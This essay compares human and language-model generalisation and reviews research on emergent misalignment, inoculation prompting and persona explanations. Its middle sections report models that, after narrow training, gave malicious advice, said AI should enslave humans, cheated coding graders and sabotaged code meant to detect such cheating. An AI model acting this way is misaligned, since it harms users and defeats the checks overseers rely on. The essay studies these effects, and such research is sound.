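People also fail to use lessons they have learned. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students solved the puzzle unaided. About 30% solved it after reading a story about a general who split up his army and attacked a fortress along several roads. That rose to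 about 75% when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Nearly half of the students who read the story could therefore apply its lesson but didn't think to do so without the hint.

### Honesty from one setting to the next

Character carries over to new situations about as unevenly as skill does. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and published the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). A child might mark their own test with the answers in front of them, or handle coins that nobody seemed to be counting. Children who were honest in one setting were only slightly more likely to be honest in another. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23, so one result accounts for only about 5% of the variation in another.

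Hartshorne and May took this as evidence that honesty is a set of separate habits rather than a single trait. Later psychologists objected that any single test is a poor measure, and that averages are much more stable. If *k* tests correlate with each other at *r*, the average of those *k* tests correlates with the average of another *k* at:

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With nine tests and *r* at 0.23, the result is 0.73. So some children are more honest than others overall. But a child's average score on the nine tests would correlate at only about 0.41 with their behaviour in one new setting.

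Hartshorne and May also concluded that urging children to be honest, or discussing honesty as an ideal, had no necessary connection with how they behaved. This would be hard to explain if people generalised from moral lessons as well as Sutskever suggests they generalise overall.

### Easy questions and new theorems

Sutskever's point about robustness is easier to test on current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each task came in four versions that differed in names, order or layout but needed the same skill. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. They got all four versions right four times in a row 86% of the time on average, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra,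 did so 92% of the time.

A drop of this kind is partly arithmetic, because a single mistake in 16 answers fails the whole task. If mistakes were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass:

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

The models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

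People might not do better on the same measure. Without calculators or other tools, they got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' score. Nobody asked them to answer all four versions four times. If their mistakes were independent, they would pass only about 21% of the tasks, though people's mistakes probably cluster too. In an experiment described in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who were asked everyday reasoning questions again after getting them wrong were only moderately consistent between their first and second answers.

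The choice of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly while they were being written, and dropped tasks that fewer than three in four people could do. People's accuracy was 80% before any tasks were dropped. The exam therefore can't show that models are less consistent than people in general.

It shows that people did worst on arithmetic, procedures and logic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

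Two other results support Sutskever more directly. When one of the better models failed a task, it usually failed just one of the four versions and got the other three right every time, so a superficial change was enough to make it fail at something it could otherwise do. And in 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a familiar puzzle, or accepted a false premise, when the question had changed a crucial detail. People make this kind of mistake too. Three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

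The gap is also closing fast. Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, passed 50% of the tasks on the strict measure, and Fable 5.2 passed 74% two months later.

Models have solved problems that no person had. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. The obvious methods for checking whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero take about *n*² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. They had made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first would save about 1% of the steps, ignoring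 constant factors, so the result matters for theory rather than for practical software.

This is very hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't go beyond their training data. The data contained no such proof, and many papers in it assumed the opposite. Models may only recombine known methods, but so does a great deal of human mathematics, and nobody can test whether models do only that until somebody specifies what a proof would need to contain to count as something more. It's still true that models sometimes give a familiar answer when one detail of a familiar question has changed, even though they can reason their way to results nobody has written down.

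By late 2026, Sutskever's description still fitted how much data models need and, to a lesser degree, how they handle small changes to easy questions, but it no longer fitted the difficulty of the new problems they could solve.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Models can also carry a lesson much further than their developers intended. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards, the model not only wrote insecure code but also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice, when asked about unrelated subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, while the original model never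 did. On a larger set of questions that they had fixed in advance, it gave them about 6% of the time.

Models trained on secure code didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. It also almost vanished when the users in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security, even though the assistant's answers were the same. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the training texts with and without such a reason are nearly identical and differ mainly in the intent they imply. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the misbehaviour was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model.

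In November 2025, Anthropic reported something similar in conditions much closer to ordinary training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat a grader. They then trained it by reward on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they knew were open to such cheating. As the model learned to pass tests without solving the problems, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

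After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

### Inoculation prompting

The comparison with the security class suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, which several groups tested in late 2025. Developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and remove the instruction afterwards.

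In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the technique on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

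Researchers trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Once the instruction was removed, the models still wrote insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. An instruction that described the flawed code also limited the wider misbehavior, but one of similar length and style that didn't mention the flaw did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the training examples less surprising. The loss formula shows why this could matter. A network gives every possible token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is:

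*p* − 1

Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 2% when nothing in the conversation suggests Spanish. The slope is −0.98, so training pushes hard towards Spanish. If the instruction raises the probability to 90%, the slope is −0.10 and the push is about a tenth as strong. Training then puts much less pressure on the weights to change in ways that affect conversations without the instruction.

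Inoculation also works in training by reward, though not in every test. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated in nearly every attempt, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small open models cheated almost every time while the instruction was present and almost never after it was removed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so only cheating could pass them. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more misaligned on other tests, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never cheated. But they also mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit.

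Tan and colleagues found that ordinary-looking instructions about writing code could still make an inoculated model give malicious answers. The training seems to tie the bad behaviour to certain contexts instead of removing it.

### Whether models draw conclusions about themselves

A familiar fact about people might explain all this. Someone who cheats in an exam may start to think of himself as a cheat and behave accordingly, whereas an actor who plays a cheat has no reason to. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as a stranger would, and that they discount behaviour that has an obvious outside reason. A request for teaching material, or an instruction to cheat, would be such a reason.

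The psychological evidence is weaker than the explanation requires. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a tiny sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, 76% of them agreed to a large, ugly billboard on their lawn, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request. The usual explanation is that the first group had come to see themselves as public-spirited. But in 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of such experiments and found a weak effect overall. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one.

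The human counterpart of the security class comparison has held up even worse in testing. In a classic experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. Some are reminded that they're free to refuse, while others have to write it. By Bem's reasoning, only the first group should come to believe more of what they wrote, because the second has an outside reason for writing it. David Vaidis and colleagues tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people in a study published in 2024. Writing the essay did shift opinions, compared with writing about something neutral, but whether people had a choice made no significant difference. So an outside reason quite reliably keeps some models from learning the lesson, but it isn't clear that it does the same for people.

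Psychologists have also collected evidence, though it is disputed too, for the reverse pattern, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one and guilt over a bad deed makes them behave better. A theory of human behaviour that could predict either pattern doesn't help much in forecasting what a model will do after it learns to cheat.

The parallel also fails for some of the model experiments. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models gave malicious answers too. Few people with unpopular tastes would conclude from them that they were evil.

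Jose and Stastny's main experiment is even harder to explain this way. Before training Llama by reward, they trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on graders as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then approved of cheating when questioned, kept to this view when challenged, and rated its own cheating more favourably. A person who sincerely thought cheating was fine would have no reason to think worse of himself for doing it. But when these models learned to cheat, they became more misaligned than models that were not trained on the documents. On a combined score from 0 to 1, separate training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

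The documents may have taught the model to express a belief without changing much else, as the title *Shallow Beliefs* implies. Either way, the model's statements about cheating didn't determine what it learned from cheating. The human parallel describes the effect of the security class fairly well, but it doesn't explain these results.

### Rival explanations

A different explanation is that a model has to represent many kinds of writer, including malicious ones, to predict text during pretraining. Training on flawed code could then make the model more likely to answer as a malicious character, even if it has no view of itself.

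Bayes' rule shows how the security class fits in. Suppose that 1% of assistants are malicious, and that a malicious one is 20 times as likely as a decent one to hand over flawed code without a warning. A single example then raises the probability of malice to:

(0.01 × 20) ÷ (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 17%

If the user asked for flawed code for a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the probability would stay at 1%. But the account is incomplete. By the same calculation, three undisclosed flaws in a row would raise the probability to 99%, yet Betley's model still gave acceptable answers to most questions after 6,000 examples.

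Experiments inside the networks give this account some support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a small set of internal directions that existed before the harmful training and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking those directions during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without that training produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also raised and lowered misbehaviour by adjusting single internal features, some related to sarcasm and deception. However, training on the human-written documents behind those features did not reliably make a model misbehave unless the researchers first turned the content into questions and answers.

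Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of an evil persona makes the effect sound more human and more general than it is. They used the model's internal activity before training to measure how close 822 test questions were to the harmful training data. The closer a question was, the worse the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the harm was uneven across questions and that the model's state before training partly predicted where it would appear.

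Format also affected the rate of misaligned answers, which fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The researchers then identified an internal direction associated with misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4% to 15%.

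The correlation of −0.73 is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues first averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. Closeness to the training data can also explain where the harm spreads, but not why flawed code leads to malice. Both accounts may therefore be partly right. Associations from pretraining could determine what kind of behaviour spreads, while closeness determines how far it spreads. The accounts still differ on whether different kinds of harmful data act through the same internal directions. Li and colleagues tested one direction at a time and the persona study tested several together, so applying the persona study's method to the rewritten data would be a fair way to settle the question.

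### Character training that stays narrow

Developers want good lessons to spread as widely as the bad ones did in these experiments. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one developer's summary of its experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the experiment in which safety training on conversations did little to repair a model's behaviour as an agent. It also fits *Teaching Claude Why*, where thousands of examples of resisting temptation helped little until the answers discussed the ethics of the situation.

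Part of the contrast arises because a good lesson has to spread further than a bad one before people say it has generalised. Betley's model became famous for misbehaving in 20% of its answers to selected questions. If training in honesty changed only 20% of a model's answers in unfamiliar situations, its developers would call that a failure to generalise.

Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation suggests another reason. A model that already answers politely and honestly assigns a high probability to such answers, so training on more of them changes its weights very little. It assigns a low probability to an assistant sabotaging its user's code, so training on examples of that changes the weights much more. If this is right, how far a lesson spreads depends less on whether it's good than on how much it differs from what the model would have done anyway. Developers should then get more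 from examples of good conduct in situations where the model behaves badly, provided that the examples don't lead it to treat those situations as a special case.

Old associations can also interfere with new lessons. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked cheating on graders to unrelated ethical positions. Models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions. The documents could create a new link but couldn't break the existing one between cheating and malice, which the model presumably learned from ordinary text.

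That should worry anyone who judges a model's character by interviewing it. The Llama models gave the intended answers about cheating when asked directly, when given hostile instructions and in long debates, but the interviews did not show what the models would be like after the next round of training.
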